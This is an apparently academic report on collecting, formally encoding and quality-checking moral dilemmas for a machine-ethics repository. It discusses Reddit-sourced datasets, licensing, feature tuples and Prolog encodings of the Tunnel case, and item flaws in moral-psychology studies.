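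Researchers who collect dilemmas online favour the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where members describe a recent, non-violent conflict and ask whether they were in the right. Other members reply and vote on the replies, and after 18 hours the judgement in the top-scoring reply becomes the official verdict. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) used Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data, to retrieve 148,691 posts from June 2013 to April 2020, with more than 18 million comments. They kept posts with at least 50 words, ten comments, a vote and a verdict, whose titles began with the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole?" or "Would I be the asshole?". They publicly released the resulting dataset of 108,307 posts.

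Their argument for using Reddit posts is good. Psychologists usually give people a dilemma with the relevant facts already picked out, and people may adjust their answers to what they think the experimenter believes. On Reddit, someone involved in the conflict has to work out how to describe it, and other members can question the description. The stories are also more varied than classic philosophical dilemmas. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 94% of them into 47 topics and found that most combine at least two topics, such as family and money.

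But many of these posts are not the kind of dilemma a repository needs. Someone who asks "Am I the asshole?" has often acted already and wants a judgement, as in the psychologists' question about the boy throwing rocks at cows. "Would I be the asshole?" is closer to a dilemma because the choice is still open. An editor could turn the first kind into the second by moving the story back to before the decision. With 108,307 posts, editors would have to automate this work or select a small fraction of the posts.

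Aijaz, Batra and colleagues automated much of the work of building *Moral Compass*, a 2025 benchmark. They collected posts from 28 Reddit forums, covering legal and professional problems as well as everyday life, and removed announcements, updates and incomplete rows by hand, which left 13,576 cases. A language model extracted the main features of each case, including who acted, how severe the consequences were, and whether the action was right, wrong or morally grey. It also summarized each case in under fifty words and generated variants with small changes, such as to how long the consequences last. Users can choose between the raw posts, the summaries and the augmented set.

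The summaries remove slang and grammatical mistakes and are easier for a program to process than a rambling post, but they must also lose a lot of evidence. In Nguyen and colleagues' collection, posts whose writers the forum cleared of blame averaged about 400 words. If the posts in *Moral Compass* are of similar length, a summary keeps about an eighth of the words. The summarizing model selects which facts to keep, although judging which facts matter was supposed to be part of the test.

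A formula then uses the extracted numbers to weigh consequences, principles and intentions. When weighted towards consequences, it classifies sacrificing five people to the trolley as morally wrong and sacrificing one as morally grey. These verdicts depend on the extracted numbers being right, but eight ethicists compared the model's output with reference answers for only 32 cases, or one in 424. Aijaz and colleagues admit that this may be too small a sample to generalise from, and add that checking every harvested case by hand would take too much time and money.

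Researchers also keep collecting new posts from Reddit, partly because language models may have trained on the old ones. Collections from the same forum can differ considerably, even within one project, so anyone citing them has to specify the exact files. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models (2026)* both use r/AmItheAsshole posts from January to March 2025. The first study's dataset contains the 1,000 posts, out of 3,272 collected, on which commenters disagreed most. The second's contains 2,939 posts and excludes deleted posts and those under 1,000 characters. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap (2025)* introduced a Moral Dilemma Dataset of 22,451 posts, but in the published version Russo, Nozza and colleagues describe it as a benchmark of 1,618 dilemmas.

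Novels are another source, since novelists are good at inventing moral conflicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity (2026)* takes 185 dilemmas from four novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky, with the largest share from *Les Misérables*. The researchers trained a language model on the 156 that passed an automatic logic check.

### Consent, licences and who posts

Reddit users whose posts end up in a collection asked a forum for a verdict. They did not agree to write test questions, and the relatives, friends and colleagues in their stories did not agree to anything. Aijaz and colleagues discuss at some length whether the posts are true, but not whether the posters consented or what licence covers their words.

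The posters published their stories to a very large audience, usually under a pseudonym, because they wanted strangers to judge them. This is a reasonable defence of reading and analysing the posts, but a weaker defence of storing them permanently. Someone who regrets a post about their marriage can delete it, but not the copies in other people's datasets. The fragility researchers excluded posts that were already gone when they collected their data, but this does not protect someone who changes their mind a month later.

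The debate researchers first obtained a list of post identifiers from Academic Torrents, a service for sharing research data, and then fetched the texts from Reddit. As a compromise, a repository could publish only the identifiers and let each user fetch the texts, so that posts deleted from Reddit would also disappear from the collection. But two laboratories that fetched the same list in different years would get different tests. For posts on sensitive subjects, it would be better to write a new case with the same moral structure instead of using the original.

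Licences are simpler when contributors submit their own texts, because they can accept a licence on the submission form. Harvesters can license their own labels and annotations, but they cannot license other people's text unless they hold the rights to it. Collections built from earlier ones have the same problem. *MoReBench* (2025) combines scenarios from two earlier datasets with expert-written cases that draw on ethics literature, debate competitions and news repositories. Anyone republishing it in a repository would need to know the terms of each source, so every entry should record its own licence and origin. A single licence for the whole collection, as in the Liverpool deposit, is easier to manage if contributors write or retell every dilemma themselves.

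A platform that asks users for consent may still not get permission to share the scenarios they design, which is the permission a repository needs. A later version of the Moral Machine site, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development used for a study, told visitors that researchers might publish their anonymous data and reuse it for other purposes. It also let them withhold their answers. This covers the judgements that visitors make, but the consent text does not mention the scenarios they design.

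A collection's contents also depend on who posts. r/AmItheAsshole had over 3 million members when Nguyen and colleagues wrote and over 22 million by 2025, but its members are people who use Reddit and enjoy judging others or being judged. The forum excludes violent conflicts. In 2018 and 2019, more than half of the posts ended with a verdict that the author was not at fault. People may post mainly when they expect support, or they may tell the story in their own favour. A test for machines built from such posts would include many cases like that of a daughter-in-law who has been wronged, and few in which the author had knowingly done something terrible.

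Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the stories may be exaggerated or invented, but assume that most are true. An invented story can still be a good test case, as the trolley problem is, because even a made-up quarrel about a wedding can present a moral choice. Invention is a problem if researchers claim that the collection shows which dilemmas people really face, or how often they face them.

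A more serious limitation for machine ethics is that the people posting these dilemmas are human. Someone posting about a family dispute knows her family, remembers last year's argument and can apologise afterwards. A household robot in the same situation would have different information and options, so somebody would have to rewrite the post before using it to test the robot.

### One dilemma, four routes

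The ways of adding dilemmas to a shared collection differ in cost, how much control moderators have, how varied the entries are, and how long the results last.

| Route | Control | Variety | Cost | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open form (DilemmaZ) | A moderator has to find duplicates and bad entries | Anything a contributor can describe | Students built it; promotion and moderation continue indefinitely | "No longer readily available" by 2026, apart from a licensed deposit |
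| Fixed editor (Moral Machine) | Nearly complete over format, little over purpose | Brake failures only | Development comes first; each new entry costs almost nothing | The generator's recipe is public; user designs depend on the site |
| Approval (STREAM) | Staff can reject any entry | Everyday situations and philosophical classics | Somebody has to read every submission | Depends on the platform |
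| Harvesting (Reddit, novels) | Researchers set the filters | Many human conflicts, hardly any machines | Cheap to collect, expensive to check | Released files last, but the original posts may not |

Suppose an engineer wants to contribute the lorry whose driving system must decide whether to take control from the driver. With an open form, she could have entered it in ten minutes, but the entry would have been available only while the site was online. She could not enter it in the Moral Machine's editor, which has no hijackers and no driver who can be overruled. On STREAM, she could submit the situation with the action "the system takes control", and perhaps again with the opposite action, and wait for approval. A harvester that collects dilemmas from Reddit would probably never find it, since people do not post there about decisions made by a lorry's driving system.

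Harvesting can therefore supply many common-sense dilemmas, but it is of little use for cases specific to machines. Those need someone who understands the machine and is willing to write them down. A form with a few compulsory headings and plenty of free text, followed by approval from a named moderator, seems the best way to receive them. The moderator could ask contributors for a licence when they submit, and deposit a full copy in a university archive every year so that the collection would not depend on one website.

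None of this gives the engineer a reason to contribute. The easiest contributors to recruit may be researchers who have just invented a dilemma to test their own system, because they have already done most of the work a submission requires. Journals and workshops could ask them to submit the dilemma to the repository along with the paper.

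## How a dilemma is written down so that machines can use it

If an engineer types her lorry dilemma into a web form as a paragraph of English, people can understand it, but most machine ethics systems cannot use it, because they work on logical formulas, lists of numbers or sensor readings. Somebody has to translate the paragraph into a form the system can use, deciding which facts to keep and which harms to list. These decisions can determine the answer before any system processes the case.

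### What prose leaves out

A logic-based system draws conclusions only from facts and rules in its own notation. If nobody has written down that a lorry kills the people it runs over, the system cannot infer it. A program that learns from labelled cases usually needs the same set of measurements for every case so that it can compare them. A robot starts with a camera image and must first find the people in it.

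Language models can take a dilemma as prose, without translation. In 2018, Bjørgen and colleagues knew of no machine ethics project that used deep learning, the technique behind these models, but they expected such a system to extract its own features from a dilemma, which might not be the morally relevant ones. Dennis and colleagues point out that a written dilemma also leaves a lot of context for the reader to infer, and that a language model infers it from whatever patterns it has captured. Two models could therefore infer different context and in effect answer different dilemmas.

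Dennis and colleagues want each benchmark case specified formally, for instance as a simulation, a set of sensor inputs or a prompt. They also want developers to be able to convert it into very different frameworks, based on the utility of outcomes, on virtues, on duties, or on causes and intentions. No existing format comes close to meeting these requirements, and most projects designed a format around their own system.

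### Nine headings and one worked example

A DilemmaZ entry had nine headings: `title`, `authors`, `dilemma_body`, `article_url`, `logic`, `feature`, `actions`, `case` and `duty_values`. The first four held the text and its source. Bjørgen and colleagues do not define the other five, but the names suggest that `logic` was for formulas and `duty_values` for numbers. The template shows every heading as a plain text field, so one contributor could list the actions as two words and another could describe them in a sentence.

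The students wanted researchers to deposit their own formal versions, but the template has only one heading for logic and nowhere to record who wrote the formulas or for which system. According to Dennis and colleagues, nobody tried to put the collection's examples into a form that a computer could use immediately. Contributors seem to have left the headings for formal versions mostly empty.

The 2018 paper translates one dilemma, Jason Millar's Tunnel. Sarah is travelling in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. As the car is about to enter a tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either drive on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah.

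### Eight features

For systems that learn from examples, Bjørgen and colleagues describe each action with a feature tuple, a list of numbers that indicate which morally relevant features the action has. They based the features on the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross named at least seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and the prevention of harm.

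The students split the prevention of harm into five features, kept fidelity, and added privacy and the user's autonomy. In their tuples, 1 means an action has the feature and 0 means it does not.

| Feature | Drive straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| f1: harms the owner or user | 0 | 1 |
| f2: harms a person | 1 | 0 |
| f3: harms an animal | 0 | 0 |
| f4: harms property | 0 | 1 |
| f5: allows external factors to cause harm | 0 | 0 |
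| f6: violates autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| f7: violates fidelity and truth-telling | 0 | 0 |
| f8: violates privacy | 0 | 0 |

Both actions get a 1 for autonomy because the car makes the choice for Sarah.

The approach generalises one used in GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns which of two actions is ethically preferable. Its training cases describe actions by the duties they satisfy or violate, and ethicists identify the relevant features. The program then searches for logical rules that separate the pairs in which the first action is better from those in which it is worse. GenEth derives its own principles this way, but only from features that people have supplied.

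The DilemmaZ list leaves out justice, gratitude and reparation, among others. If a hospital robot has to choose between two patients who need the same bed, and the only difference is that one has waited longer, both actions get the same tuple. A program trained on these tuples could not learn to favor the patient who has waited longer, because the tuples don't record waiting time.

### How a damaged car decides who dies

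A system that receives the two tuples still needs a way to compare them. Bjørgen and colleagues leave the comparison to whatever ethical theory the system implements, and they do not claim that their representation is the best. The simplest rule, used here only as an illustration, is to give each feature a weight, add up the weights of each action's features, and choose the action with the lower total.

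Let w1 be the weight of f1, w2 the weight of f2, and so on. The totals are:

- drive straight: w2 + w6
- swerve: w1 + w4 + w6

The weight for autonomy appears in both totals and cancels out. The car therefore swerves only if w2 > w1 + w4, that is, if harm to the child counts for more than harm to Sarah and damage to property combined.

If the system only counts violations, every weight is 1. Driving straight has two violations and swerving has three, so the car drives straight and the child dies. Without the entry for property, each option would have two. The child therefore dies because swerving would damage property, which hardly anyone would defend as a reason.

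If the two lives count equally, w1 and w2 are the same, and the condition for swerving becomes 0 > w4. Any positive weight for property, however small, then makes the car drive straight. A developer who wants the car to spare the child has to give the child's life more weight than Sarah's.

How a contributor fills in the tuples matters as much as the weights. Hitting a child would probably damage the car too, though less than hitting a wall, and a contributor who marked f4 for both actions would produce a tie. Another contributor might regard driving straight as letting something happen and mark f5 instead of f2. The count would stay the same, but a developer who considers allowing harm less serious than causing it would have another reason to let the car drive on. The tuples also record a bruise and a death with the same 1, and they cannot record that the child ran into the road by mistake.

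### The same dilemma in Prolog

For logic-based systems, Bjørgen and colleagues translated the Tunnel into the syntax of Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. The facts include `passenger(sarah, car)`, `type(road, narrow)` and `can_do(car, drive_straight)`. The fact `person(child)` encodes only that there is a person labelled "child". It includes nothing about age, so a system with a rule about protecting children could not apply that rule.

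A Prolog rule starts with its conclusion. The sign `:-` means "if", and the conditions come after it. All four rules in the paper have the parts in the wrong order. One of them reads:

```
do(car, drive_straight), at_location(child, entrance, tunnel)
    :- violates(drive_straight, f2).
```

Taken literally, this means that the car drives straight and the child is at the tunnel entrance if driving straight harms a person. The harm has become the cause of the accident. A standard Prolog system would reject the rule anyway, because only one statement may stand before the sign. The corrected version is:

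```
violates(drive_straight, f2) :-
    do(car, drive_straight),
    at_location(child, entrance, tunnel).
```

Given that the car drives straight, a program can now infer that this violates feature f2. With the other rules reversed in the same way, it can also infer that swerving left or right makes the car hit the wall, which violates f1.

That gives one violation for each choice. The Prolog version leaves out the damage to property and the loss of autonomy, which the tuples include. A system that counts violations would drive straight if it used the tuples and find a tie if it used the corrected rules. The same students wrote both versions of the dilemma for the same paper, so two systems that used different versions might reach different decisions for reasons unrelated to their ethics.

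The vocabulary also has a smaller inconsistency. The paper uses the predicate `feature`, with the feature before the action, to express that turning on a camera violates privacy, but the rules for the Tunnel use `violates`, with the action first. A program that searches for one predicate would miss the other, so a repository needs fixed lists of both predicates and headings.

### Causes, intentions and utilities

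HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", uses a richer format. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, designed it so that several ethical principles could assess the same description of a situation. The principles include utilitarianism and the principle of double effect. The format, which they call a causal agency model, has six main parts. A contributor could fill them in for the Tunnel like this:

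- **Actions:** drive straight, swerve.
- **Background:** the child is in the lane.
- **Consequences:** the child lives or dies, Sarah lives or dies, the car is a wreck.
- **Mechanisms:** the child dies if the car drives straight while the child is in the lane. Sarah dies, and the car is a wreck, if it swerves.
- **Utilities:** +1 for each survival, −1 for each death, −0.1 for the wrecked car.
- **Intentions:** driving straight is meant to save Sarah, and swerving is meant to save the child.

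A utilitarian system adds up the utilities. Driving straight totals 0 and swerving totals −0.1, so the system chooses driving straight, again because of the price of the car.

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which builds on the same kind of model, formalises the principle so that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one, and the good must outweigh the bad overall. Swerving meets the first requirement because Sarah's death is not what saves the child, who would be just as safe if Sarah survived the crash. But neither action has a total above zero, so the principle forbids both. If the contributor had valued the child's survival at 1.5 and the child's death at −1.5, swerving would total +0.4 and be permissible.

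The contributor chooses the utilities, so somebody who uses the entry to compare two ethical principles may not realize that the results also depend on the contributor's opinion of what a child's life is worth. The utilities can be very detailed. *Specifying Agent Ethics* includes a model of a smart home that controls the lights during a fire at night, and it assigns a negative utility to having the lights on because they use resources.

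The strength of the format is that it records how consequences come about, which a system needs to know to check whether a harm is a means or a side effect. It can also record what happens if the agent does nothing. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) note that a representation of the trolley problem had to include the fact that inaction would cause five deaths. In the Tunnel, a contributor could easily treat driving straight as doing nothing and list swerving as the only action. The only listed action would then be fatal, and the system might keep the car in its lane for that reason alone.

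Sarmiento and Bourgne also list some formalised moral rules, including one that forbids any action whose consequences are purely bad. DilemmaZ's tuples for the Tunnel record only violations, so this rule would forbid both driving straight and swerving. A causal model avoids that result because it includes the survivors.

Nallur objects that a person has to build each causal model in advance, and that the machine cannot revise it when circumstances change. If the wall turned out to be a bank of soft snow, somebody would have to rewrite the mechanism. This limitation is serious for a car on the road but matters less in a repository, where contributors write every case in advance.

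Even within HERA, different ethical theories need different headings. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes a version for the Kantian rule against treating people merely as means. Its files must list the people concerned and record whether each action affects them for better or worse.

Another way to handle several theories is to keep them out of the dilemma. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) presents a format called Genet, which stores an ethical theory in a separate file. One example file encodes the theory that right actions are those God commands, for a train company facing the trolley problem. It lists principles, such as the prohibition on killing, and the kinds of beings that count morally. A repository that adopted this division would store the Tunnel once, without utilities, and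 developers would apply their own theory files to it. The contributor would still have to decide which consequences to mention.

### Which qualities matter, and to what kind of machine

Choosing what to mention is the third of four challenges that Dennis and colleagues set for any benchmark. They call the relevant features "morally salient qualities", meaning anything that helps someone understand why a choice counts as ethical or unethical, such as dignity, privacy or the utility of an outcome. Existing systems vary widely in which qualities they include. Most concentrate on health and safety, but some include psychological well-being or privacy. GenEth's list of ethical considerations includes a robot's readiness to do its job, which determines when it recharges its battery, although Dennis and colleagues remark that most people would not regard charging as an ethical decision.

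If a machine gives its reasons in terms of these qualities, buyers can also see what it sacrifices when every option is bad. A hospital might reject a robot that ranks privacy above preventing a fall, even if it gave acceptable answers on the test cases.

Some military systems follow the laws of war, which forbid attacks on cultural heritage sites. A system can obey that rule without deriving it from an abstract value. For such a system, a list of qualities would be incomplete without the rules that apply.

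The Tunnel also shows why Dennis and colleagues want contributors to consider what information the machine would have when it starts to decide. A real car would detect an object of a certain size in its lane and estimate how likely it is to be a person. It could not predict with certainty that hitting the wall would kill Sarah, who has a seat belt and an airbag.

Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance of killing the child if it drives straight and a 30% chance of killing Sarah if it swerves (these percentages are invented). Each death has a weight of 1 and the wrecked car a weight of 0.1. The expected harm is 0.9 for driving straight and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for swerving, so the car swerves. When both deaths were certain, the same weights gave totals of 1 and 1.1, and the car drove straight. An author who makes the outcomes certain to simplify the dilemma may therefore get the opposite answer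 from the one a car would reach with realistic estimates.

### Seven scenarios from a care home

The case descriptions in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) come closer to meeting these demands. Ramanayake and Nallur wrote seven scenarios after reading the literature and talking informally with care workers, elderly patients and relatives. A table lists each scenario's main robot type, the people involved, the place, the values in conflict and the other robots to which a modified version would apply.

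In one scenario, a telepresence robot carrying a video call is about to enter a common room. The remote caller wants it to go in, but some of the patients there may not want strangers to see them. DilemmaZ's features could express this conflict, with f8 for entering and f6 for stopping, but they could not show whose autonomy or privacy is at stake. This matters in another scenario, where the person receiving the call is happy to take it in a bedridden patient's room but the patient is not happy with that. The caller and the receiver both have a claim to autonomy, and a single f6 cannot represent both.

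Ramanayake and Nallur also show that the answer depends on what a robot can do. A monitoring robot follows a patient to the bathroom, and the patient tells it to stay outside. If the robot can only enter or wait, it has to choose between the patient's well-being and autonomy. A more capable robot could wait until the patient has been inside for longer than usual, then check for an emergency and alert a care worker. If its battery is low, it could also use the time to recharge, but it might then be away when the patient falls. That risk makes GenEth's concern with readiness look more reasonable.

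The right behaviour also depends on the care home. A home that uses telepresence for medical visits might prioritise the caller, while one that uses it for family calls might prioritise the patients' privacy. Ramanayake and Nallur mainly want robot makers to choose deliberately and tell the home what they chose.

Their table has no column for the robot's possible actions or for the information it has. These details are in the accompanying prose, which is one reason why, as Dennis and colleagues note, the set still needs work before a computer can use it.

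### Categories for searching

Users also need a way to find a particular case, such as one about a bathroom and a monitoring robot. The British research programme Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) faced this problem when it built a library of experimental scenarios about people's trust in machines. In *A Practical Taxonomy of TAS-related Usecase Scenarios*, Masters, Young and colleagues (2023) started with seven categories, such as the type of risk and the kind of interaction. They wanted to identify scenarios that would work in many fields, so they recorded whether a scenario depended on a particular field, but not which one.

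The team held a workshop with 18 potential users and received 16 replies to a questionnaire. The participants wanted to search by their own field and to see sample sizes and results. Only one respondent mentioned wanting scenarios that did not depend on a specific system or approach.

The team solved this by separating the web form from the underlying classification. Contributors answer plain questions, and the software converts the answers into the library's categories. If a contributor ticks more than one test environment, for example, the software can classify the scenario as transferable without the contributor having to know what that means. A repository of dilemmas could likewise ask "Who has to act?", which is easier to answer than whether a case concerns decision-making or decision-aiding.

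The finished TAS Library has four categories for the nature of the interaction and four for the experimental conditions, according to its *Explanation of Terms*. One of the categories for experimental conditions is the type of system, which can be a robot, a vehicle, a virtual agent such as a chatbot, or an embedded system that the user hardly notices, such as a healthcare monitor. A repository of dilemmas could adopt this category almost unchanged but would have little use for the categories for trust.

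The original method also allowed each scenario only one value per category, which would not work for moral qualities because a dilemma normally involves at least two. For the physical side of a scenario, Masters and colleagues mention a better model, the Safety Pool database for testing self-driving vehicles. Its thousands of scenarios use a grammar that both people and machines can read, with terms for junctions, weather and manoeuvres. This grammar could describe Sarah's road precisely, but not the moral qualities at stake there.

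*A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* proposes a standard template that would follow the example of the TAS library, but it does not yet list the template's headings.

### A filled-in entry

A template that combined these ideas might produce the following entry for the Tunnel.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | The Tunnel |
| Origin and licence | Jason Millar, 2016. Retold by the contributor, who releases the new text under a Creative Commons Attribution licence |
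| Class | Machine ethics dilemma |
| Text | A self-driving car carries one passenger, Sarah, towards a narrow tunnel. A child trips and falls in the lane. The car cannot stop in time. It can drive on and hit the child, or swerve and hit the wall |
| Machine and role | Self-driving car. It acts and does not advise |
| Ability tested | Choosing |
| Known when deciding | A small person is probably in the lane. The stopping distance is too long. There is rock on both sides of the tunnel and one passenger on board |
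| Not known | The child's age, why the child is there, and whether either collision would be fatal |
| Options | `drive_straight`, `swerve` |
| What follows | `drive_straight`: the car hits the child and suffers slight damage. `swerve`: the car hits the wall, which injures Sarah and wrecks the car |
| People affected | The child, Sarah |
| Relevant qualities | Harm to a person outside the car, harm to the passenger, damage to property, the passenger's autonomy (disputed) |
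| Applicable rules | None stated. Traffic law may apply, depending on the country |
| Formal versions | Feature tuples by Bjørgen and colleagues, which mark property damage for swerving only. Prolog rules by the same, with the order corrected. Neither contains weights |
| Purpose | Describing a machine's values, not scoring. No reference answer |

The text differs from the original, in which both deaths are certain. A contributor who wants to keep them certain should submit that version as a second entry, because a car might reasonably treat the two cases differently.

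Each formal version comes with its authors' names and a note of what it leaves out. A developer can therefore reject one version without rejecting the dilemma, or add another version beside it. The table contains no utilities, so anyone who wants to run the case through HERA has to supply them and can publish them with the results.

All this would take the engineer with the lorry much longer than ten minutes. A moderator could require her to supply only the text, the machine, its options and the information it has, since she is better placed than anyone to do so. Somebody who knows Prolog could add the rules later.

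## Checking the quality of contributed dilemmas

A contributor can complete a template and still submit a poor entry. The case may already be in the collection under another title, or the text may omit the fact that decides the answer. Psychologists have more experience with these faults than machine ethics researchers because they have shared sets of written dilemmas since 2001. One influential early finding from those sets turned out to depend on a few bad items.

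### The faults that DilemmaZ's builders expected

Bjørgen and colleagues expected that users might enter the same dilemma twice, submit something that is not a dilemma, or describe a dilemma badly or incompletely. They also worried that contributions from untrustworthy sources could damage the credibility of the whole collection.

In the prototype, only a human moderator checked the quality of contributed dilemmas. Its builders planned to add a program that would estimate the relevance of each new text by comparing it with the stored dilemmas. They also considered user accounts, which would let the moderator see what each person had contributed and check that the person was genuine.

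A validated account proves who sent an entry but doesn't ensure that the entry is clear. Accounts would help most against contributors who have a stake in the results. A carmaker, for example, could raise its car's score on any benchmark that drew on the collection by submitting forty clear, original cases that the car already handles well. A moderator would notice this only by looking at the company's submissions together, so each account should record the contributor's employer and any system the contributor has helped to build.

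### Duplicates and variants

The simplest way to look for duplicates is to count shared words. A program divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts together. "The car hits the child" and "The car hits the wall" share three of their five distinct words ("the", "car" and "hits"), so their similarity is 0.6. "A vehicle strikes a boy" shares no words with the sentence about the child, so their similarity is 0. A program that relied on this measure would flag the sentence about the wall as a likely duplicate of the one about the child, but miss the sentence about the boy, which describes nearly the same event. Ignoring "the" hardly helps, since the similarity of the first two sentences only falls to 0.5.

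A better program compares meanings. A language model can convert each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and they usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A result of 1 means that the directions are identical. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the sentence about the child becomes (3, 4), the one about the boy (4, 3) and the one about the wall (5, 0). Each list has length 5. The similarity of the child and the boy is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and that of the child and the wall is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6, so the program would now flag the right pair.

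In practice, two long dilemmas about the same tunnel will probably get similar embeddings even if they end differently, and a single "not" can reverse a moral situation without changing the embedding much. If a patient agrees to a risky operation in one entry but not in another, the program could easily treat the two as the same case. It should therefore only suggest possible duplicates. In a collection of 1,000 entries, it could compare a new submission with all of them and show the moderator the five closest.

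If the two cases differ only in wording, the moderator merges them and keeps both sources. If they differ in an element that might matter morally, she keeps both as variants, links them, and records which element changed. "A vehicle strikes a boy" is a duplicate if the contributor had no reason to write "boy". It is a variant if he wants to know whether a machine treats boys and girls alike, in which case he should also submit a version with a girl.

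Moderators should not delete variants, because researchers often need nearly identical texts. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of ways to measure high-stakes moral decisions, describes how Fleischhut and colleagues tested the effect of hindsight. They wrote dilemmas about actions with probable side effects and created three conditions that differed in what participants knew about the consequences. An automatic duplicate filter might have deleted two-thirds of that material.

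### Cases in which nobody has to choose

It is harder to say what counts as a dilemma than what counts as a duplicate. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, describe in unusual detail how they screened their own drafts. The team included computer security researchers and a moral philosopher, and it began with dozens of scenarios that resembled situations the security researchers had encountered. Many of these had one of four faults:

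- Some came too late. Researchers had already done something questionable, and a conference committee had to decide whether to accept their paper.
- Some were open-ended. They described a problem and asked what the researchers should do, and the team could spend hours exploring the possibilities.
- Some were not dilemmas, because the right answer was fairly clear. In one kind of case, the authors of a paper had simply assumed that approval by a university review board settled every moral question.
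- Some were indecisive. The harms and benefits of the options were so similar that nobody could apply an ethical theory without many more facts.

The team turned these faults into criteria. The decision must lie in the future and offer two options. Consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, must clearly recommend one option, and deontological theories, which start from duties and rights, must clearly recommend the other. In one early draft, a committee had to decide whether to accept a paper that had used stolen data. In the final version, researchers have to decide whether to study the data.

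Kohno and colleagues could check themselves whether a scenario met the criteria for timing and number of options. To find out whether it was really a dilemma, they presented drafts in university seminars and courses and revised whatever was ambiguous. They do not report how often readers agreed with them, so their criteria come from practical experience rather than an experiment.

A repository could adopt the timing criterion unchanged, and it would catch the case of the boy throwing rocks at cows and many Reddit posts. The limit of two options is too strict, because a care robot might enter the bathroom, wait outside, or check on the patient after a while. Requiring theories to disagree would exclude every common-sense dilemma, and those are the dilemmas whose answers testers can score most safely. Even Kohno and colleagues kept some easy scenarios, because comparing two easy cases with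 different answers can show what changes the answer.

Easy entries are therefore welcome, but contributors have to label them as easy. Researchers who mix unlabelled easy cases with hard ones can get results unrelated to how people handle dilemmas.

### How a few bad items produced a finding

In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues asked people in a brain scanner about two sets of dilemmas. They classified a dilemma as personal if the proposed action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group by means other than deflecting an existing threat. By this definition, pushing someone off the footbridge is personal and diverting the trolley is impersonal.

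Greene theorized that people reject personal harms because of a fast emotional reaction, while approving of a harm that saves more lives takes slower, deliberate thought. The answer times seemed to confirm this, because participants took longer to approve of a personal harm than to disapprove of one.

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the dilemmas one by one and found that the effect came from a small number in which the harm had no good justification. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, mentions a case from the same set in which participants are asked whether it is appropriate to murder an annoying architect. Nearly everyone says no, and there is little to think about. When McGuire and colleagues removed the items in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the proposed action,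 the effect disappeared.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people answer ten real dilemmas and five cases like the architect's. On each real dilemma, half approve and half disapprove, and every answer takes 7 seconds. On each of the other five cases, everyone disapproves in 4 seconds. The 500 approvals then average 7 seconds, while the 1,000 disapprovals average (500 × 7 + 500 × 4) / 1,000 = 5.5 seconds. Approval appears to take 1.5 seconds longer, although approving and disapproving take the same time on every real dilemma.

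Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the effect was an artefact but not that his theory had lost its support. Partly because another researcher, Liane Young, had already told him about the problem, he and his colleagues had run a new experiment using only dilemmas that had a clear benefit and divided people. A second mental task slowed participants when they approved of the harm but not when they disapproved of it. Greene also cited studies of patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. In one, the patients approved of such harms about five times as often as the comparison group.

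So the theory may well be right, but the original answer times were not evidence for it. The fault was not visible in the averages for whole categories, and researchers found it only when they looked at the results for each item. Greene agreed that researchers should check each item routinely. A repository could make this easy by storing answer times and approval rates with every entry.

### Why agreement is a poor filter

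Some psychologists have restricted their studies to "high-conflict" dilemmas, which divide participants. A moderator could similarly reject any dilemma on which nearly everyone agrees. Kahane considers the psychologists' restriction an improvement but thinks it rests on a mistake, because whether a dilemma sets utilitarianism against its rivals depends on its content, not on how many people disagree about it.

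His example is the surgeon dilemma. Few cases separate utilitarianism from other theories more clearly, but because almost nobody approves of the killing, the filter removes this dilemma along with the architect case.

The filter also lets through flawed dilemmas. Kahane reports three problems that Rosas and Koenigs found in high-conflict dilemmas. Sometimes the sacrifice also saves the person deciding, sometimes the victim would die anyway, and sometimes the victim caused the danger. Participants may approve of the sacrifice for any of these reasons rather than because of the number of lives saved.

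Kahane's main objection is that even well-made dilemmas reveal little about utilitarian thinking. A utilitarian wants to maximise everyone's welfare, counts strangers as much as her own children, and rejects every moral rule that gets in the way. Most people who would sacrifice one person to save five hold none of these views. They accept two ideas from ordinary morality, that more lives matter more than fewer and that a rule against harming people can give way in an emergency. If a contributor labels an option "utilitarian", testers could easily conclude that a machine choosing it is utilitarian.

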